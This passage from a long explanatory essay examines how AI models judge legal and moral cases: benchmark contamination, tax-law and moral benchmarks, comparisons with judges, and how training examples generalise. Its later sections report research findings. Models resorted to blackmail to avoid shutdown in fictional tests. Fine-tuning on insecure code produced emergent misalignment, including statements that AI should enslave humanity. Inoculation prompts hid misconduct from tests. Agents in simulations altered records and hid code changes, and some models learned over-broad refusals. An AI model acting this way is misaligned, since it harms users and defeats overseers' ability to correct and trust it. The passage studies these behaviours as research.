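Pretraining also undermines the usual way of testing. An office that trains a network on its own file can hold some claims back. Hardly anyone outside the developer can search the pretraining text, so a published judgment or exam question may be in it, perhaps with the answer. Researchers call this *contamination*. Suppose a share c of the test cases leaked into training, and the model gets all of those right. If its accuracy on the other cases is a, then

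score = c + (1 − c)a.

If a model scores 90 per cent on a test and gets every leaked case right, its accuracy on fresh cases depends on how much of the test leaked into its training data. Its accuracy is about 86 per cent if 30 per cent of the test leaked, but 50 per cent if 80 per cent leaked, which is no better than tossing a coin on yes/no questions.

### Checking for contamination

The easiest check is to rename the parties and change the dates and places. The model then can't use a famous name to retrieve the outcome, but unusual facts can identify a well-known case just as easily.

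Researchers can also test a model on rewritten cases. When only the wording changes, a drop in the score shows that the model depends on the wording. If the score holds steady, the model may still have memorised the answers, because rewording leaves them correct. Changing a decisive fact, as in the contrast pairs, is a better test because it makes the memorised answer wrong.

Another option is to use cases decided after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. That text cannot include the final ruling, but it may include earlier rulings in the same dispute or news reports about it. A lower score on such cases is also hard to interpret, because the law or the mix of cases may have changed.

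Newly written cases avoid these problems, but experts' time is expensive, so researchers often have a language model write them. For *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote 500 arguable criminal cases, covering around 400 possible charges, for use with simulated jurors. But a model is likely to write cases resembling those it was trained on, so they will mostly be new instances and new combinations.

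In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and on versions that GPT-4o had reworded to describe the people and things involved instead of naming them. With the rewording, average accuracy fell from 63.5 to 43.7 per cent in law and from 61.5 to 41.6 per cent in ethics, but by only two points in history.

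These figures justify only suspicion. Each subject had only about 17 questions, and describing something instead of naming it can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. One of the paper's tables gives the average drop as 7.0 points and another gives it as 11.5. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29 per cent on the original questions, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That is so low for a strong model that the testing procedure may have been at fault.

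### Tax cases with new numbers and new rules

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful study of how models apply American tax law. It starts with SARA, a public collection of tax cases from 2020. Some questions are about whether a statement follows from the case and the statute, and others are about how much tax someone owes. The models received the statute along with each case, so they had to apply the law but did not have to remember it.

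The researchers first gave the models a quiz. Each question showed an original SARA case among machine-made rewordings of it, and the model had to pick the original. To allow for a model's habit of favouring certain positions in the list, they calculated

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the model picked the original and p_e is how often it would have picked that position anyway. On the most cautious version of this measure, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.5 per cent, GPT-5.2 about 67 and GPT-4o 24.5. Models with higher quiz scores also tended to do better on SARA's yes/no questions. That suggests contamination, although a capable model might recognise the original simply because the rewordings sound machine-made.

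The researchers then built a new test set, SARA+, by having GPT-5.2 change the numbers in the cases by up to 30 per cent, the numbers in the statute, or both. SARA also contains every case and rule as a program in Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, so the researchers could run the altered programs to get the new right answers without paying tax experts to work them out.

The study tested twelve models in two ways. In one, the model answered directly. In the other, it only translated the case into Prolog, and a program applied rules that people had already coded. The table shows the models' average scores, in per cent.

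| Question and method | Original cases | New numbers in the case | New numbers in the statute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions involving numbers, model alone | 93.2 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 78.1 |
| Yes/no questions involving numbers, with Prolog | 94.1 | 94.6 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| Exact tax owed, model alone | 58.3 | 52.9 | 56.1 | 49.6 |
| Exact tax owed, with Prolog | 82.9 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

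Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflated the original scores. The most striking evidence is in the yes/no results, where GPT-5 fell from 98 to 73 per cent when both sets of numbers changed, while GPT-4o, which had the lowest quiz score, stayed at 80 per cent.

But the new yes/no questions may also have been harder. The researchers made false statements by changing the correct tax by only 1 to 5 per cent, so a small miscalculation could lead to the wrong answer. Asking for the exact tax avoids this problem, and on those questions new numbers in the case had a smaller effect. They lowered scores by about five points on average when the models worked alone and about four when Prolog did the calculation. Contamination therefore probably raised the original scores, but by an uncertain amount.

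A case with different numbers is a new instance. A case with the same facts but changed thresholds is closer to a new combination, because a different part of the statute may now apply. Rewording the cases that needed no calculation had almost no effect on the average score, which went from 88.8 per cent to 88.2. None of the changes introduced a legal concept missing from the original statute, so the study did not test new kinds of case. Prolog helps only where someone has already written the rules out in full.

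### Delphi

Answers to moral cases can't be checked against a tax code, so researchers have mostly compared models with people. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an act and receive a verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave a full account in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

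Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training a pretrained language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Most of these judgments came from American crowd workers, who are paid small sums for online tasks. In the 2021 preprint, people checked Delphi's answers about situations held back from training and accepted 92.1 per cent of them. GPT-3, a much larger model without this training, reached 52.3 per cent when given no examples, so size alone was not enough at the time. The held-back situations came from the same collections as the training data, so this mainly tested Delphi on new instances.

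Changing the circumstances of an act tests a model on new combinations of act and circumstance. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi called ignoring a phone call from one's boss "bad". It gave the same verdict when the call came during workdays, but accepted ignoring it during a meeting. The verdict changed only when the added fact was a good excuse, so Delphi was doing more than matching the words "ignoring a phone call".

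Delphi did not always treat excuses sensibly. Its developers reported that it struggled with unlawful acts, and they thought that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Visitors to the website found stranger verdicts. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that its verdict on buying Christmas presents for one's children was favourable at $15, $15,000 and $15 million, and unfavourable only at $15 billion. Other visitors obtained racist and pro-genocidal statements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

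These examples show that a high score on held-back cases is a poor guide to how well a model will judge the questions the public types. The visitors' questions came from a different population than the held-back cases, and some may have been of kinds that Delphi's training data didn't include. The examples don't give an error rate, because people looked for failures and shared the most striking ones.

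Critics also objected that the judges, American crowd workers, were a narrow group. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related criticism, that the project was meant to find out what is right but collected data on what people think is right.

In reply, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of American participants. They accept that it has limited cultural awareness and is prone to bias, and they suggest combining learned judgements with explicit moral principles. This description answers the charge that too much is claimed for Delphi, but it also means that the 92.1 per cent score measures only agreement with one country's crowd workers. The score is not evidence that Delphi would suit a hospital in Lagos, or that its judgements are correct even in the United States.

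### The ETHICS benchmark and newer moral tests

Part of Delphi's training data came from ETHICS, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgment. For the harder of its two test sets, the researchers kept examples that other models had tended to get wrong, which removed many that a model could answer from superficial cues.

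The best model in the original paper, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary test set and 47.9 on the hard one. GPT-3, given a few examples, averaged 39.3 and 32.3, while random guessing would score about 24. Some of the drop on the hard set was inevitable, because the researchers had selected its examples for their difficulty. But the drop also suggests that the ordinary score depended partly on cues that had little to do with ethics.

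Models have improved greatly since 2020, but a high score on ETHICS would no longer be good evidence of how they judge new cases, because the benchmark has been public for six years. The ethics questions that Reddy M and Karmakar reworded have the same problem, because they came from MMLU's Moral Scenarios section, which reuses short stories from ETHICS.

Researchers now often write new dilemmas instead. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on whether a witness should report a crime. The researchers combined three types of crime with four levels of severity and four degrees of closeness between the witness and the offender. They asked the models whether reporting the crime was right, whether people do report it, and whether the model would. With variations in wording, there were 1,296 prompts.

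The models favoured reporting more often for severe crimes and less often when the offender was a friend or relative. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. When asked what was right, every model had a median reporting rate above 90 per cent. The models predicted that actual people would report much less often, particularly when the offender was close to the witness. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what was right.

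This experiment does test new combinations, and the verdicts changed in an orderly way, but it has no list of correct answers. Four people judged a subset of 80 scenarios, mainly to check the models' predictions about human behaviour. The experiment therefore shows whether a model is consistent, and a model with bad moral judgment could also be consistent.

### Why training on moral cases may not carry over

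Liu and colleagues suggest that moral training sometimes generalises poorly because language models learn similarity from which words appear together, while the moral point of a situation often isn't in its words. For example, annotators gave the same label, for undermining authority, to kicking a child out of his own birthday party and to hiding one's cannabis smoking from one's mother, although the descriptions have little in common. This label is a *moral foundation*, one of a few broad concerns that some psychologists believe underlie moral judgments.

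The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict such labels. It did much better on its training cases than on new ones. They then simplified the task to two labels and increased the training set from 1,000 cases to as many as 210,000. Accuracy on new cases did not improve for a collection of everyday situations and improved only slightly for a collection of conversations. When they trained BERT to tell whether film reviews were favourable, more examples brought accuracy close to 100 per cent.

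To see which training cases a model relied on, they fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on moral judgments. For each new situation x′, they drew a random sample of training situations and gave each one a score,

S = cos(h(x), h(x′)) × P(y | x).

h is the list of values inside the model for a situation, and the cosine measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The second factor is the probability that the model gives to the training situation's own label, so a precedent counts for less if the model has not learned it well. The researchers split the sample into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. The model was more likely to give a new situation the labels from the high-scoring half for 97.1 to 99.8 per cent of new situations, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

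The models performed better when they had to name the moral foundation before giving a judgment. Mistral's score for word overlap with the annotators' judgments rose from 0.230 to 0.464 in one collection and from 0.071 to 0.314 in the other. The models also relied less on very similar precedents. But in most of the comparisons, the ten training situations that best supported a new judgment were no more likely than before to involve the same moral foundation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were still using similarity of text, but more flexibly.

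The link between similarity and judgment is convincing, but it isn't evidence of a fault by itself, because any system that judges by precedent should favour the labels of cases that are similar in relevant ways. The results for 210,000 cases are better evidence of a problem, though inconsistent labels could also explain them. Liu and colleagues think the task was learnable because BERT's accuracy on some of the training sets approached 100 per cent, but networks have also reached that level when trained on images with random labels.

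The study also used small models. A much larger one may represent the birthday party and the hidden cannabis as similar after pretraining alone.

### Comparing models with judges

For legal cases, researchers can compare models with professionals. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which made four versions.

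Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

A second experiment asked which state's law should apply to a traffic accident in which a passenger was hurt. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the experiment compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges and varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a precise rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 followed the law every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law. Some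 of the judges' departures from the law may not have been mistakes, because a flexible standard leaves a judge some discretion.

Both experiments test the models on several new combinations of familiar features. But the experiments repeated earlier studies, and the war crimes appeal was based on a real case, as Posner and Saran (2025) explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*. The training text could have included the materials and even the judges' results, and renaming the parties would not rule this out.

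Whether the models did well depends on what counts as correct. They applied the stated law more reliably than the judges did, but GPT-4o was a poor predictor of the judges' decisions. Posner explains that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. For example, if a judge spares a defendant out of sympathy but gives a technical reason, a model trained on the opinion learns the technical reason and not the role of sympathy.

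Models have done worse when they had to produce a complete legal decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 extracted details such as dates and parties with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72 per cent and the accuracy of the legal reasoning averaged below 40 per cent. The best answers could look professionally drafted to a non-expert, but judges found them less precise than a competent candidate's. The exam was a familiar type of task, so models can score poorly even without an unusual kind of case.

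The choice of model can matter more than the facts. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study of 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. The systems decided whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if the other party would be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. Legal scholars have argued about this question for decades, so neither answer is simply wrong. But a court or company that bought one of these systems would be choosing a theory of contract, perhaps without realising it. One model's result is therefore weak evidence about another's, so *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on the same disputes.

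### Will larger models solve the problem?

The best argument for optimism is that newer models have improved on altered cases as well as on published ones. When Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in both the tax cases and the statute, GPT-4o calculated the exact tax in 15 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 74 per cent. Memorised answers can't explain that difference, because the right answers had changed. GPT-5 scored six points lower than it had on the original cases, much less than its 59-point lead over GPT-4o. All the models in these experiments now have more capable successors.

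Experts sometimes prefer a model's answers to those of their peers. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions typical of a contracts course, then rated answers without knowing whether a professor or an AI had written them. They rated the AI's answers higher. Because the questions were newly written, the AI is less likely to have seen them in training, but they were deliberately typical, so they were new instances of familiar kinds of question. Explaining the law to a student is also easier to check than deciding a real dispute.

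If people would not get a perfect score, a model should not be expected to either. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) measures how far the answers of models and ordinary respondents fall from the average answer of a crowd. A typical person misses the average by 21 to 23 points, GPT-4.1 by 19.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 by 22.9. For learning what people in general think, asking one of these models is therefore about as good as asking one person, but not as good as surveying many people.

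Pretraining on more text can also expose a model to kinds of case that would be new to a network trained on a single office's file. But a larger collection still cannot include a kind of dispute that nobody has written about, and it may contain thousands of confident opinions on a superficially similar one. The tax results show that a model can misapply a rule even when it is given the complete text.

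None of the experiments described here clearly tested a new kind of case. The questions that members of the public asked Delphi may have come closest, but nobody compared them systematically with the training data. To make that comparison for a current model, a researcher would need access to its pretraining text and a way of deciding which differences make a case a new kind. Outsiders cannot use the Good–Turing estimate because they cannot count the kinds of case in the training text.

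Researchers could get round this by inventing the law, as Bench-Capon did with his hospital benefit. They could make up a legal status, decide 50 cases under a hidden rule, give the model 20 of them as precedents and ask it to judge the other 30. The answers could not be in the pretraining text, and including near misses among the 30 would test whether the model had inferred the rule. The researchers would still have to describe the status in ordinary words, which would bring their old associations. A made-up duty to "shelter" a neighbour's data, for example, might lead a model to borrow from housing or privacy law. The researchers could measure that influence by renaming the status and seeing whether the verdicts changed.

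## Does conduct taught by examples carry over to situations outside the examples?

Conduct taught by examples often carries over to new situations, but not always as the developer intended. The systems described so far mostly judge cases and leave any action to people. A chatbot or an AI agent also acts, by giving advice, refusing requests, writing code or sending emails. Developers teach much of this behaviour through examples, so gaps in the examples and wrongly learned rules affect what these systems do as well as what they conclude.

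### Demonstrations and comparisons as precedents

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model (train it further) on *demonstrations*. Each demonstration pairs a request with a response for the model to imitate. The request is the case and the response is its label. Training reduces

−log P(response | request),

which is the pretraining formula applied only to the words of the response. The model becomes more likely to give that response to that request, and to respond in a similar way to requests that it represents as similar.

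A demonstrated response contains more information than a single label such as "permissible", because it also has a length, a tone, a level of caution and an apparent attitude to the user. Training pushes the model towards all of these at once, and the example doesn't show which one the developer cared about.

Developers also use *preference comparisons*, in which a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. They train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r, so that for a request x and responses a and b,

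P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))).

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance that people prefer response a, and a two-point lead for a means an 88 per cent chance. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly. The reward model is also a network that judges new cases by past ones, and the assistant can learn the reward model's mistakes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives an example in which annotators rewarded evasive answers to potentially harmful questions, and the resulting models refused to discuss anything near a touchy subject.

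### What can people ask an assistant to do?

The target population for a benefits office's network is the claims the office will receive. For an assistant in open use, it is everything anyone might ask. For an agent, which can use tools such as email, it also includes whatever the agent encounters while working. Nobody can take a random sample of all this in advance. Developers can sample past conversations, but those contain only what people asked earlier, less capable models.

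An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next. If it has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, about 40 per cent of 50-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. Demonstrations in which everything goes well don't show what to do after a mistake.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a gap of this kind in its own training. In a fictional test, an AI agent learned from company emails that the employee about to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think the model had too little guidance for such situations and fell back on its pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In a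 related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

The company's reward model seems to have had the same gap. When the researchers used its scores to select training examples for these dilemmas, the results were worse than when they only removed the examples of bad conduct.

### Keeping the precedents on file

A developer can store precedents for a model to consult instead of training the model on them. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a method they first proposed in 2023. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one, by comparing lists of numbers that a language model computes from each text. A person or a language model then decides which of these cases are precedents for the new one, and the outcomes of those precedents determine the decision.

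Chen and Zhang compared this method with deciding by written rules on two tasks. The first was to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. The second was to rate how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5, as a particular group of people would. The correct answers were the decisions and ratings already on record. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate using precedents was than using rules.

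| Community or group | Gain when people decided | Gain when a language model decided |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen such posts but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: had seen such posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmITheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less in the last community because its moderators were lenient even in ambiguous cases.

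After choosing the precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdict. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the rules. People were apparently better at recognising relevant precedents than at drawing their own conclusions from them. The exception was again AmITheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions made with the rules.

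The test favoured the method because Chen and Zhang drew the precedents and test cases at random from the same records, so most new cases probably had close precedents. The 95 participants judged only ten cases each. The results are good evidence that a community's past decisions contain norms missing from its written rules, but they don't show how well the method would work on a new kind of case.

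In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed using precedents to guide an assistant's own answers. They started with 33 requests for legal advice, many from Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be. In six small workshops, twenty legal experts considered five types of response, from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and explained what would affect their choice. For the game company, their choice would depend on where it operated, what data it collected and whether any users were minors.

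GPT-4 then rewrote the requests to vary one of these dimensions at a time. For example, it wrote one version in which the company's advertisers collected no data, another in which they collected data independently, and a third in which they shared it with the company. Members of the public would rate each type of response from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, possible harm to themselves, and possible harm to others who asked the same question. They could also correct the generated cases.

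Variants that differ in one respect can serve as near misses, but only for the differences the experts thought of. Feng and colleagues describe the rating procedure but report no ratings, so the paper offers a design for a repository but no evidence that one improves an assistant's conduct.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning, unlike consulting a file of precedents, changes the model itself, sometimes far more than the examples would suggest. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese summary of the study, reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave *misaligned* answers, meaning ones that were harmful or hostile to people, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while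 the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

They also ran two controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The second control shows that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Giving code with a hidden flaw to someone who wants working software is also an example of harming a user, but the same response is helpful if the user asked for insecure code in order to study it.

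The examples therefore fit at least two rules: a narrow one, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to be the kind of assistant that harms people. Testing on programming requests can't show which rule the network learned, just as ordinary test cases couldn't show that Bench-Capon's networks had ignored a claimant's age.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, so a quick look at the training data might not reveal the danger.

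The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. The model produced its own answers and received only a score, which rewarded inaccurate ones. Since a score contains much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that the broad behaviour draws on something the model already represents.

### Why does the training spread?

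Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns to represent various characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that bad examples strengthen the malicious ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits a model's internal values into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the feature changed the conduct.

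Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers between 17 and 35 per cent of the time. After training on good advice in the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. Strengthening a single feature in one of the models trained on good advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 per cent.

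They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Text about wicked characters may therefore affect a model's conduct less than examples of an assistant answering wickedly. The language model's wording may also matter, since the questions and answers differed from the documents in both wording and format.

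Other explanations concern the intentions that the examples imply, or the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has properly tested them against one another. The starting model clearly matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's internal numerical values before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get bad answers afterward.

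The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the measured rate depends on the questions, the language model that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour. When they tested a model, they left out items from the field it had been trained on. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Training the same models on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the prompts are unlikely to have caused the misalignment.

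Repairing the damage may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery, after 40 examples, in a model trained on risky financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They worked mainly with one model and one type of advice, so their finding doesn't refute Wang's, but it shows how a model can respond to a feature of the examples, such as their length, that nobody meant to teach.

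Developers can also influence what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example of insecure code. The trained model showed almost no broad misalignment under ordinary instructions. The behaviour returned when they told the model it was evil, and to some degree when they told it that it wrote insecure code or even secure code. The training had tied the bad conduct to certain prompts without removing it, so a test without those prompts would have missed it.

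### Does it help to explain the examples?

If an example alone doesn't make its lesson clear, a natural remedy is to include the reason. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. For training, they generated other, similarly structured dilemmas and kept only the responses in which the AI resisted temptation.

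The researchers had the model answer these dilemmas under added instructions, such as to be honest and to respect human decisions, to get responses with more ethical reasoning. They then removed the instructions, so the training data contained only the dilemmas and the better-reasoned responses. In a separate dataset, users faced dilemmas and the AI gave them advice. A model revised this advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have.

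| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, revised to fit the constitution | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision | about 3 million | 19% |

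(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent shows the benefit of better reasoning, but the training dilemmas resembled the tests. The advice data are stronger evidence that the training carried over to new situations, because in those examples the AI only advised a user who faced a dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI faced the dilemma itself and could act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct.

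A model trained on situations like those in a test can score misleadingly well on it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail tests, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

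Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. It is hard to tell whether this conflicts with the finding that stories about villains did not reliably make models misbehave, because people wrote the villain stories, while language models wrote Anthropic's, many of which were about AI characters.

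All these figures come from Anthropic alone, which trained the models, wrote the tests and measured the results. It acknowledges that its methods may work differently elsewhere. The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instructions asked for honesty and deference to people and may have changed the responses in other ways. A cleaner experiment would keep the actions the same and compare the true reasons with equally long reasons taken from other cases.

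The tests also cover only some kinds of misconduct. Anthropic describes later simulations in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was standing in for someone else. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone may still do these things.

### Cases or principles?

Caputo argues that abstract principles leave too much for the model to interpret. A model told to be just takes the meaning of "just" from its pretraining text, and nobody can easily predict how it will apply the word to a new situation. He discusses Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model assesses responses against written principles and the developer trains on those assessments. Researchers found that a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, worked surprisingly well, but more specific principles gave them better control over particular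 behaviours.

Decided cases show what people mean by a word like "just". Caputo, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that they also make agreement easier. People with different moral theories can often agree that an assistant should refuse a particular request, even if they would never agree on the principle behind the refusal.

Caputo accepts that cases don't remove the need for interpretation, because the model still has to use its own idea of justice to work out what a set of just decisions has in common. When he wrote most of the essay in 2024, nobody had trained a language model on a case repository. He says experiments must show which approach works. He has since begun working with the researchers behind the case-based proposals, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

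Reasons can narrow down the rules that cases leave open. In the earlier benefits office example, two granted claims that agreed on five features left 32 possible rules. If the official adds that she granted both partly because the claimants had applied on time, that eliminates every rule that ignores lateness, leaving 16. If she names all the conditions that mattered and says that nothing else did, only one rule is left.

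A principle without cases has a different weakness, because it can be hard to apply. The office can learn what matters from "Help people in genuine need", but not whether someone with £2,900 in savings is in need. A few decisions on either side of the line would help to settle that. If a particularist such as Dancy is right, the office also needs cases that show when a feature that usually counts in favour of an action stops doing so.

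Reasons help only if they are the real ones, and Posner's remark about the "official story" suggests that judges' published reasons sometimes aren't. Explanations a language model writes for training examples may have the same fault, since a plausible explanation can fit a good decision without being the reason it is good.

Caputo suggests combining the two approaches. People would choose principles, then decide sample cases to show how they want them applied. For an agent, two of these cases might involve an engineer who has falsified a safety record. In one case the agent reports him to his manager, and in the other it threatens to report him unless he cancels its shutdown. Both actions use the same damaging information, but a model trained only on the verdicts might learn to avoid threats, avoid mentioning shutdowns or prefer talking to managers. A principle against coercion would identify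 the relevant difference, and the two cases would show that the agent may still report wrongdoing.

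## How can a system recognise a case unlike its precedents, and what should it do then?

Language models often choose a precedent even when none of the options fits, as *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) shows. The experiment used CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions in which a court cites an earlier case and states its holding, the point of law that the case decided. CaseHOLD removes the holding, and the model has to pick it out from five similar options. Demir replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 test items with a similar one from another case, and gave every item a sixth option, "none of these".

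The experiment compared six generative models, which write out their answers, with four *decision models*, which give a probability for each option. The table shows three of each.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct | Accuracy on the original five-option task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 78.3% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 84.9% |
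| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 67.4% |

Jev was the most cautious model, but it also declined about a quarter of the items it could have answered. Accuracy on the original task was a poor predictor of caution. pplx-decider and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally accurate on that task but differed by almost 19 points when no holding was correct. The generative models ran on low reasoning settings with a single prompt, so they might do better with other settings or prompts.

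Because the opinions are public, Demir checked for contamination on 406 items from the original task. Replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. But when Gemini 3.8 Flash had only the citation, it picked the right holding 74.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The models can therefore recall much of this case law but mostly don't need to do so to answer. The check didn't cover the altered items, so it can't show whether recalling a case helps a model detect when the correct holding is missing.

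The right answer can be missing from a network's options even when the case is familiar. Demir's passages all came from one collection, and changing the list of options did not make them less familiar. A network that sorts benefit claims into "grant" and "refuse" has the opposite problem, because the right answer is always on its list, even for a kind of claim that was absent from its training cases. It needs some sign other than a missing answer to recognise that a claim is unfamiliar.

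### Low confidence

The simplest sign is low confidence. Networks that sort cases usually compute a raw score z for each label and turn the scores into probabilities:

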